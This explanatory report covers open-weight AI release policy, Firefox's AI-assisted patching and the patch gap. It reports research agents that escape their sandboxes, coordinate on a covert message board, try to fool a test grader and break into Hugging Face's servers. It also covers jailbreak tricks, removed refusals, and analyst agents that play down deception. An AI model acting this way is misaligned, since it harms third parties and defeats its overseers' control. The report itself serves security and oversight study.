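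Distillation may also copy good answers more easily than the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that open-weight models "can be superficially quite strong" but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. He was commenting on AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 lagged further on long attacks than on short tasks. He did not blame distillation, and smaller training budgets could also be the cause.

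Closed developers can make distillation harder by filtering requests and closing suspicious accounts. But filters on American models cannot stop a rival from building its own practice tasks to teach its model the missing skills, and GLM-5.3 is the best example. DeepLearning.AI describes how Z.ai had the model attempt tasks in simulated workspaces, graded the results automatically, and trained the model towards whatever had succeeded. This method, reinforcement learning, does not need a teacher model that can write exploits. Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, so distillation may also have contributed.

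### Theft

A thief who copies a frontier model's files immediately has the whole model, without the filters that run on the developer's servers. The files are not especially large. For example, GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters would fit on an ordinary hard drive at one byte each. Running many copies of such a model takes specialised computers, so theft is more useful to a state or a large company than to an individual.

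In January 2025 the US government put export controls on the weights of some closed AI models, partly to keep them from foreign adversaries, as FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reported. It rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Such a rule can stop an owner from selling or sending weights abroad, but it doesn't prevent theft.

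The public evidence for theft is weaker than for the other two routes. The Llama leak of 2023 happened after Meta had shared the weights with selected researchers, so it does not show that anyone can break into a well-guarded lab. But a thief who had taken a frontier model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might too, so the few known cases are a poor guide to how many thefts there have been.

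### Why nobody can undo a release

The June order to Anthropic worked because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls. Most of the world could not use Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and it came back with additional safeguards. After 27 July, no government could do the same to Kimi K3. Moonshot could take down its own page, but copies on other people's computers would keep working.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses its monitoring and filters, and AISI notes that users can often easily reverse the model's refusal training. Some models refuse little to begin with. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking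 test on it. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their developers can fix these flaws for every user.

For loss of control, developers' inability to repair released copies matters more than users' ability to remove refusals. A person who removes refusals usually still wants a model that does what he tells it. But suppose researchers discover a fault nobody wants, such as agents built on a certain model tending to copy themselves to outside servers when their operator tries to end a job. The developer of a closed model could withdraw it from all its users the same day. If the model were GLM-5.3, Z.ai could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but anyone who missed or ignored the notice would keep running the faulty one, and nobody has a list of the copies.

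Users may also introduce faults when they retrain a model. CFG warns that retraining can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, and that standard tests often miss the change. A closed laboratory has a limited number of versions to examine, whereas Z.ai cannot examine every retrained copy of GLM-5.3, and a fault may exist in only one of them. A faulty copy would still need enough skill to escape and keep running, but if it did, no central authority could correct it.

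### Abilities drawn out after release

Tests at release can miss what people will later get a model to do. When Llama 3 405B was released in July 2024, no test would have shown that a thousand worked examples could cheaply turn it into a reasoning model, because the method did not yet exist.

The LessWrong commenter who gave this example was answering a proposal that developers should stop releasing open models shortly before the models could replicate autonomously. He thought the rule would fail because a model might be well short of that threshold at release, then reach it once someone at the frontier worked out how to train the ability into it. He wanted regulators to look instead at training compute and at how well a model predicts text, which he considered better guides to its potential. The person he was answering replied that policymakers would never adopt measures of text prediction,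 and that a compute limit would come too late for Llama 3.

GLM-5.3 is a real example of this worry. Z.ai reports that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. GLM-5.2 had been publicly available under an MIT licence since June, so anyone who downloaded it already had the base that Z.ai turned into a model much better at hacking within about two months. Even if Z.ai had never released GLM-5.3, a competitor could have tried to get the same result from the older weights.

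Retraining Llama 3 405B on a thousand examples would have been cheap, but the commenter only described it as a possibility. Z.ai did achieve its improvement, but with an experienced team, a great deal of training and more practice environments than its staff could build by hand. Scott Alexander's claim that people who download a model cannot improve it may therefore hold for most hobbyists, but it is wrong for companies, and cheap training data can make it wrong for hobbyists too.

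### The dispute over open weights

These releases came during a public argument over whether to regulate open-weight models. In July many large technology companies backed an open letter against regulation, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it later. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most signatories had business interests in open models, and that many wanted to curb the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites a New York Times report that both companies were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which were undercutting their prices. Almost everyone in the dispute had an interest in the outcome, so their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

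Supporters of openness argue that defenders need capable models too. Z.ai wrote that a world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield". It had some evidence, because Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models declined to help. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated. He argued that attackers move faster than defenders, because a hospital can't change its tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, but a browser company with its own security engineers can move much faster than a hospital.

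A second argument is that if the best models are all closed, a few companies and one or two governments decide who may use them. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron warned about an America that could "turn off the switch", and the order to Anthropic had just shown that it could. AISI worries about misuse, but it also sees a benefit in the fact that nobody can alter or withdraw an open model that people depend on. This also means that nobody can recall a dangerous one. A rule that let governments withdraw open models would remove much of the protection these models offer against government control.

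Openness also allows outside scrutiny. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to weights. But this scrutiny tends to come too late to affect the release. While Moonshot was hosting Kimi K3, the British and American institutes could run only some of their tests, and AISI planned to run the rest once the weights were out.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. DeepLearning.AI replied that the alarm might be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 had never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. This was a weak reply because Brockman's warning was about GLM-5.3, which, according to Z.ai,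 had already scored far higher on the same benchmark.

Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) makes a stronger objection, which is that the remedy of banning Chinese models in America would hurt the American start-ups that use them and do little for safety. The model that had recently broken containment was OpenAI's and ran in an American data centre, and sanctions on Chinese companies cannot reduce the abilities of models that are already public. Chatham House is right about models already released, but a review before release could still affect the next one.

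As a compromise, CFG proposes that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe it has proved to be. Z.ai did a brief version of this when it gave security partners access before everyone else. A longer period of partner-only access would preserve most of the benefit to defenders without releasing the weights. But it would not satisfy people who worry about concentrated power, because somebody would still have to choose the partners.

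### Who decides how long the window lasts

The developers chose both release dates. Z.ai's was the more cautious release, and its pause lengthened a lag of four to seven months by roughly a tenth. That was enough time to send warnings but probably too little to fix a thousand serious flaws in other people's software. An equally able company could have released sooner, and nothing in American policy would have prevented it. On 4 August the White House told leading American developers that its voluntary testing programme would leave out open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

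China's government may decide whether weights like these are released. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed requiring export licences for the weights of any model that passes one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ operations of training computation, two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on some public ranking. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold. Kimi K3 is over the second. GLM-5.3, which caused more alarm about hacking, is well under both, so a rule without the ranking threshold would not have covered it. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that the restrictions would not apply to access through websites and apps. Companies could therefore still sell a model as a service without publishing it.

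By November, before any final rule, Chinese developers had become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot and Tencent had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4, and that Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Alibaba can therefore still withdraw its model. Reducing an ability before release offers less protection, because others could try to train the missing skills into Kimi K3.1 Pro, and GLM-5.3 gained much of its skill through later training.

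The draft exempts technology that is already public, including the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It could allow more time to prepare for future models, but ChinaTalk notes that it also gives companies a reason to publish large models before it takes effect.

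## Firefox and Claude Mythos Preview: what defenders did with a head start

The extra months that a capability lag provides help only if defenders use them. The best evidence that defenders can do so comes from Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser. In spring 2026, its engineers used Anthropic's newest models to fix hundreds of security flaws, some 15 or 20 years old, before any open-weight model had comparable capabilities.

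### From 22 flaws to 423 fixes

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers first tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could rediscover known flaws in old versions of Firefox. Claude found many of them, but it might have read about them in training, so the researchers had it look for new flaws in the current version. It reported the first within twenty minutes. Over two weeks, the researchers scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, which included 22 security vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

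Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting the flaws than at finding them. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts, and the model managed to exploit only two flaws. Those exploits worked only in a test environment without Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote in March that this gave defenders the advantage, but that the advantage was unlikely to last very long. Defenders had lost it by April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

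Mozilla's engineers meanwhile found dozens more flaws, according to Attack & Defense's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026). Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how they did it. Earlier trials with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had produced too many false alarms to be useful. The new system required the model to confirm each suspected flaw by writing a test that triggered it. Many copies of the model ran in parallel, each examining one file, and the engineers built further tools to remove duplicates and track each flaw until a fix shipped. They started with Opus 4.6, so when they got an early version of Mythos Preview, they only had to swap the models.

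Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws fixed in April, and Mozilla fixed all 271 in a single release, Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third by older methods.

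CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* compares April's total with roughly 420 fixes over the previous 14 months. Mozilla's post does not give the figure of 420, but it fits the monthly ranges, which add up to between 360 and 500 if January 2026 was like the months before it. So Mozilla made more than a year's worth of fixes in a month, with over 100 people contributing code.

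Not all of the 423 flaws would have let an attacker take over a computer. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, but it rates flaws by the kind of crash they cause and generally doesn't check whether anyone could exploit them. An attacker also usually needs several flaws, for instance one to run code inside the sandbox and another to get out. Still, every fix removes a possible link from such a chain. Some older defences also held up without new fixes. According to Mozilla's logs, the models repeatedly tried a type of sandbox escape that an earlier design change had made impossible.

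Mozilla's method also reduces how much defenders need to trust their stronger models. Running a test shows whether it triggers the reported flaw, and people reviewed the fixes. These checks would not have revealed flaws that a misaligned model could have found but not reported. However, Mozilla also used other models and older search methods, which might have found those flaws.

### Mozilla's claim that defenders can win

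In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced the 271 fixes and said that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Willison (2026) attributes the announcement to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer.

Holley argues that attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. A skilled attacker could spend months looking for a flaw that automated tools had missed. If a model can find everything an expert can, defenders can also find those flaws with little effort. Holley's team had seen no type of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview could not, nor any that an elite human researcher could not have found. He concludes that the flaws are finite and that defenders will be able to find them all.

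But the finite supply of flaws can still grow, because Mozilla's engineers constantly add code to Firefox. They have to find flaws faster than they create them. Holley concedes in a footnote that AI-written code might become too complicated for people to understand, which would make this harder. Mozilla had not run out of flaws to fix by October. Firefox 159 came out on 27 October, two weeks after Firefox 158, and fixed 167 flaws, including 108 high-severity ones, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. OpenAI had reported 41 of the 167.

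As Braun and Kerschbaumer explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026), Mozilla now lists internally found memory flaws individually instead of in groups. The total of 167 is therefore not comparable with those in older advisories, but it is still a lot for one release.

The capability-lag argument doesn't need a claim as strong as Holley's, because before a weaker model spreads, defenders only have to fix the flaws it could use. The head start was very valuable in this case. Holley's post appeared by 22 April, just over four months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. In Anthropic's tests on flaws in Chrome's V8, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026).

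By September, anyone could have used a model with similar exploit-building skills to attack the same flaws if Mozilla had done nothing. But Mozilla had shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025, according to Antipov (2026) in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*.

### Who else had early access

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the model's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons for avoiding a general release. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

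The blogger jyn writes that the two programmes have worked with companies, foundations, governments and non-profit groups across the technology industry. The companies running them later began selling both as products, while still giving free credits to security organisations. This is a sensible way to share scarce access, because one repair by a browser maker protects everybody who installs it.

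It does less for organisations that run software but don't write it. A hospital can't use Mythos Preview to repair a scanner's software if only the manufacturer can change the code, so it has to wait for the manufacturer, which may not be in either programme. Organisations without security engineers would gain little from direct access, because they would have nobody to fix the flaws the model found. jyn is especially concerned about local governments and hospitals, which are unlikely to get money for this work elsewhere. When the Commerce Department suspended foreign access to Mythos 5 in June, it also cut off any defenders outside the United States who relied on the model.

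### The patch gap

A security fix protects users only once they install it. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed. Firefox's code is public, so a fix usually appears there before Mozilla tests and releases the update that contains it. Users then have to install that update. Until they do, an attacker can compare the old and new code, work out what was wrong, and attack them. Mozilla tries to make this harder by describing security fixes as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026).

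The patch gap used to be less dangerous because few experts could build an attack from a fix, and it took them a long time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 published flaws.

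Early access for defenders can make the patch gap more dangerous if attackers learn to analyze fixes quickly. Mozilla's 423 fixes in April protected users who updated, but attackers could also study each fix for clues about how to attack users who hadn't.

### Two studies of attacks built from fixes

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how quickly models can build such attacks. They chose 18 security fixes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Each model got the code change, a short description of the flaw's severity and location, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. Without internet access, it had to trigger the flaw in the old copy, then turn it into a working exploit. The researchers ran three trials at each stage.

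Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws and built exploits for eight of them. It finished the first in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The fixes in the study had been public for a median of 19 days before Mozilla released them to users. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, triggered 11 flaws and exploited two.

The researchers then tested whether the models could use 21 flaws in the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, to turn an ordinary user's limited access into full control of the machine. Mythos Preview did this with eight of the flaws, at an average cost of about $2,000 each, and none of the other models did it with any. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. Organisations that use such ratings to decide what to patch first may therefore be leaving the wrong flaws for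 later.

Both tests left out much of a real attack. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine by itself, so the exploits did not have to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows attacks assumed the attacker already had a foothold on the machine. Neither test required the model to find victims, reach them or avoid detection. The researchers also turned off Anthropic's safeguards. Since Mythos Preview was a closed model with restricted access, the study was mainly a warning about what would happen once others had a similar model.

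That happened within months. On 29 October, Epoch AI published a report in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 attacked the complete Firefox browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises the report. For each version of Firefox, the model had some basic tools, only the information that was public on the day of release, and up to 48 hours. An attack counted as a success if visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer.

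GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took about 12 hours, and each successful attack cost roughly $1,000 in computing. According to KIberblick, the model chose the flaws itself and worked without help after the opening instruction. No provider's safeguards stopped it, although Ament and colleagues had described the task as a security exercise.

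The $1,000 does not include setup costs. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker might need to do some of this work too, but only once. Ament and colleagues also spent around $100,000 on Google's Chrome without comparable success. They warn that this is weak evidence of Chrome's safety, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. In a different kind of test, Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash information about two known Chrome flaws, and Kumari reports that the model combined them into a working exploit for about $20.

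According to KIberblick, the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions relied on both published fixes and a flaw that nobody had made public, which GLM-5.3 found again in every attempt. This counts against the view that the side with the stronger model wins. Mozilla had been searching Firefox with frontier models since February, yet a weaker model still found a flaw Mozilla had not fixed. Mozilla had either missed an old flaw in its searches or released a new one before finding it. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.

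The head start therefore worked better for old flaws than it does for new ones. Few attackers could turn April's fixes into exploits at the time, and most users had months to update before GLM-5.3 came out. When Mozilla publishes a fix now, it is immediately visible to people who have a model that can turn it into an exploit. Even if frontier models stay six months ahead, Mozilla may have only a day or two to get a new fix to its users.

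Mozilla has responded by shortening the patch gap. According to Antipov, it has halved Firefox's release cycle and moved to weekly updates. It also keeps certain tests secret until the update ships, because they can reveal how a flaw works. Mozilla has since set out a plan to stagger fixes for different layers of the browser (on 29 October, according to Thomas in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*). An attacker who learned about one flaw from a fix would then have to find the next flaw without such a clue. This should help, but Epoch's result suggests that a model can sometimes find the next flaw on its own. Mozilla has not said when the plan will take effect.

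### Five steps inside the window

Five things have to happen in the preparation window before a head start protects anyone:

1. Access: someone able to fix the software gets the stronger model.
2. Discovery: they find the flaws.
3. Repair: they write and check the fixes.
4. Distribution: they release the fixes to users.
5. Installation: users start running the corrected version.

If these steps together take longer than the capability lag, the dangerous model spreads before they are finished. The patch gap covers the last two steps and often part of the third. Once capable attackers are common, this gap also has to be shorter than the time they need to build an attack from the fix. A defender can finish all the steps within the lag and still have too long a patch gap, as Mozilla did in the autumn.

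Firefox is close to the best case for defenders. By late April, Mozilla had released fixes for the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found, and users only had to install them. Firefox downloads updates automatically, so most users just have to restart it. Mozilla can work much faster in an emergency. When contestants demonstrated two attacks on Firefox at the Pwn2Own hacking competition in 2025, Mozilla released fixes within 11 hours of the second, according to Attack & Defense's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q2* (2025).

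Companies can be slow to update even Firefox. The security vendor ThreatDown reported in 2024 that many had left seven serious Firefox flaws unpatched, and suggested they did not want to disrupt staff with forced restarts. Xiao and colleagues cite Microsoft's Autopatch service as an example of fairly quick updating. It typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 per cent of an organisation's computers and forces a restart only on day 11. By comparison, Mythos Preview took about half a day to write its eight Firefox exploits.

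Hospital and factory equipment is much harder to update. Xiao and colleagues note that medical devices and industrial control systems often have fixed maintenance periods, use software that only the vendor can change, or must keep running almost constantly. jyn adds that some critical systems need a technician on site. Suppose the maker of a hospital scanner gets access a month after Mozilla, takes two months to find and repair the flaws, and needs another month to test the update. If the hospital services the scanner twice a year, it may take six more months to install the update. The scanner would then be fixed ten months after Mozilla got access, while most estimates put the capability lag at two to seven months.

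Nobody repairs abandoned software, so a longer lag doesn't help it. Its owners can only replace it or cut it off from networks. jyn's example is a power grid that still runs Windows Server 2012 and isn't helped by fixes to Linux. Some copies of Firefox will soon stop getting repairs too. People on Windows 8.1, macOS 10.14 or anything older can only use an extended-support version, which Tamindir says Mozilla will update until March 2027.

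| Step | Firefox | Hospital or factory equipment | Abandoned software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | From February 2026 | Depends on the manufacturer | Nobody to give it to |
| Discovery | Days to weeks | Depends on the manufacturer | Perhaps only by attackers |
| Repair | Over 100 contributors | Often only by the manufacturer | None |
| Distribution | Weekly, or within hours in an emergency | Often months | None |
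| Installation | Automatic download, then a restart | At the next maintenance period | None |

### Which harms this defence would blunt

In all of these tests, people told a model to attack. But a rogue system with the same skills could look for the same flaws, and GLM-5.3's ability to work for many hours without help makes that more plausible. Work like Mozilla's would leave the system fewer flaws to exploit if it tried to take over other people's computers, steal the passwords saved in their browsers or spread from one company to another. Widespread repairs would also slow it down, because it would have to keep finding new flaws as defenders fixed the old ones.

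Other ways into a computer would stay open. According to a 2026 Verizon report cited by Hive Security, attackers exploited software flaws in 31 per cent of data breaches. Flaws were the most common way in, but most breaches did not involve them. A rogue agent may not need to break in at all, because its operator has probably given it passwords and access to some systems for its work. In that case, limiting what each agent can reach would help more than fixing the browser.

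Mozilla's work would do almost nothing against persuasion or fraud. A system that talks an employee into transferring money, or convinces its operators not to shut it down, doesn't need a flaw in the software. People's susceptibility to deception is also hard to fix even after it has been identified, because a company can't correct it with an automatic update.

This kind of defence is even less suited to biological threats. A rogue system that knew how to help somebody make a pathogen could do so from its own computers without exploiting any software flaws. DNA screening and vaccines depend on laboratories, factories and regulators in many countries, none of which can deliver a fix to hundreds of millions of people in a week.

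## The Hugging Face break-in: when the stronger agents were the attackers

Mozilla had a stronger model than its likely attackers, and months to use it. Hugging Face was in the opposite position in July 2026, when agents running inside OpenAI, on models at or near the frontier, broke into its servers. OpenAI's staff had not ordered the attack and discovered their agents' part in it only a week after it ended.

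### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public with safeguards. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist at hard problems and cooperate with other agents. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the research model powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay them, but it set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report.

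In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that 22 per cent of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from this group.

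Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. All the sandboxes fetched software from one shared internal service, and on 8 July an agent found that it could leave notes there for others. About 1,200 agents used this message board over the next five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could have produced the right answer to any task without hacking anything. They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a grader would check how they got the flag. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but most of what the agents did next was an attempt to fool it.

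Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold details of the grader or records of earlier attempts at the test. They reached the internet through an unknown flaw in the shared service and found access credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. On 11 July they used weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes uploaded data to run commands on its servers, and about 700 agents joined in. In less than 13 hours they went from one compromised process to administrator-level access on several clusters of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

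### How the companies found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to separate serious signals from routine noise, flagged the intrusion. The company shut the agents out on 13 July, but the attack had already lost most of its force. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Nobody knows how Hugging Face would have fared if all 700 agents had kept going.

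Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a separate alert led OpenAI's security staff to investigate the company's agents, and a day later the two companies realised they had been tracing the same stolen credentials. OpenAI made its own public disclosure on 21 July.

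OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call let the run continue. In early July the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed that hole and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood what the messages between agents meant when the tests restarted.

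Alexander's six months of warning can start only when a laboratory understands what it has seen. OpenAI had about six weeks of signs and responded mainly by fixing a piece of software. It disclosed its role within a day of finding the connection, but this is only weak evidence against Andrew Dickson's worry that laboratories will hide serious incidents, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

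The two companies were also on good terms. Hugging Face's Clem Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier on Security suggests the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. In that case, the two companies might have been less willing to compare credentials, and identifying the attacker could have taken much longer.

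### Evidence that the danger starts at the frontier

The researchers Dickson questioned in 2024 expected dangerous behaviour to appear first in closed models, and the break-in fits that prediction. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation, and the model mainly responsible had never left the company.

The break-in also took a frontier laboratory's resources. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and some could work for days with far larger budgets than its commercial products allow. Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the message board. Few weaker actors could pay for a run on that scale. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free computing credits just to analyse the records.

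Once OpenAI understood the problem, it could also switch the agents off. It stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July and had ended all training and use of the research model by 25 July. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running. So it took nine days to find every copy, even though they were all on OpenAI's own computers. If the model had been open-weight, no company could have found every copy. The loss of control lasted only as long as the agents went unnoticed, which is serious, but much less serious than a loss of control that nobody can end.

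We can't tell from one incident how often open models go wrong, though. OpenAI kept records of the agents' reasoning and actions, but many people who run open models don't. Hugging Face could not tell from its own logs whether the attacker's model was open-weight or a closed one with its safeguards defeated. If OpenAI had never matched the credentials, the attack might have been blamed on a criminal using a downloaded model. Some company could already have an unsolved break-in that was caused by an open model going wrong.

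OpenAI expects this ability to spread beyond frontier models. In its report, it predicts that attackers will copy the method and improve on it, and it calls such attacks a credible threat to companies in the near term. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its failure as a problem for the whole industry, but the prediction is reasonable. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than seven weeks after the break-in.

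### What GLM-5.2 did for the defence

Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and needed to work out what they had done. Its staff first tried to analyze the logs with frontier models through commercial services. The logs were full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards of the providers, which Hugging Face doesn't name, blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

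GLM-5.2 helped them reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They finished in hours work that would usually take days. Because they ran the model in-house, they also didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

Fortune (2026) wrote that Hugging Face had also used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to detect the attack, but Hugging Face's own account does not support this. Hugging Face credits detection to its monitoring system, without naming the language model inside it, and credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis. The analysis didn't fight off the agents, but it may have sped up the recovery, since a list of compromised credentials presumably helped staff decide which ones to replace.

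GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it refuses few requests, which also helps attackers. In June, hackers on online forums were already sharing simple ways to get around its remaining limits, such as claiming to be protecting their own company, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

### Who has a strong model in an emergency

The capability-lag argument assumes that defenders have the stronger models. Hugging Face's model matched a closed model from February in hacking ability, while the agents that attacked the company ran on OpenAI's newest. OpenAI had also turned off its filters for the agents, but the commercial models that Hugging Face tried first still had their filters on.

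Hugging Face was the weaker side, but it still got its servers back. It owned the machines, so it could rebuild them and cancel the credentials, and a cancelled credential doesn't work however skilled the attacker is. Some of the remaining agents noted that they had lost access and waited for it to return. This is encouraging because it means defenders don't always need the better model. But it is also a problem for the argument that strength relative to the defenders decides the outcome, since that implies Hugging Face should have lost.

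Hugging Face still lost code and credentials over the weekend before it beat the attackers. A stronger model might have spotted the intrusion sooner, but only if it had been ready for use that Saturday. A company that applied to Anthropic's or OpenAI's special access programme when it noticed the attack would probably have been too late, because the agents spread in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face advises others that, before an attack, they should choose and test a capable model they can run themselves. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise warns security teams not to assume that their tools will accept real attack material.

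That advice suits a company with its own AI hardware. Under Hugging Face's post, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would work for organisations without any, and another replied that four small machines were enough to run GLM-5.2. Even if that is right, a hospital would also need somebody who knew how to set up the machines and what to ask the model.

Wijk and colleagues ran into the filters too. They were investigating inside OpenAI at its invitation, but GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards still interfered with their work until OpenAI gave them a version without the hacking filters. They call this access crucial. A provider can therefore solve the problem for people it knows, if someone with authority is available to decide. Removing the filters for everyone would be a poor solution, because they might well have stopped the original attack. Wijk and colleagues think the filters would likely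 have blocked many of the agents' actions, and Hugging Face says its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

### Whether defenders can trust it

Easier access to the newest models helps defenders less than it seems to if those models are unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part in the break-in, and a few weeks later the investigators had to use the same model to find out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long to read, so they handed the analysis to Sol agents and checked what they could.

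The agents made many mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another Sol agent to review the case, it answered that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the board had approved the behaviour.

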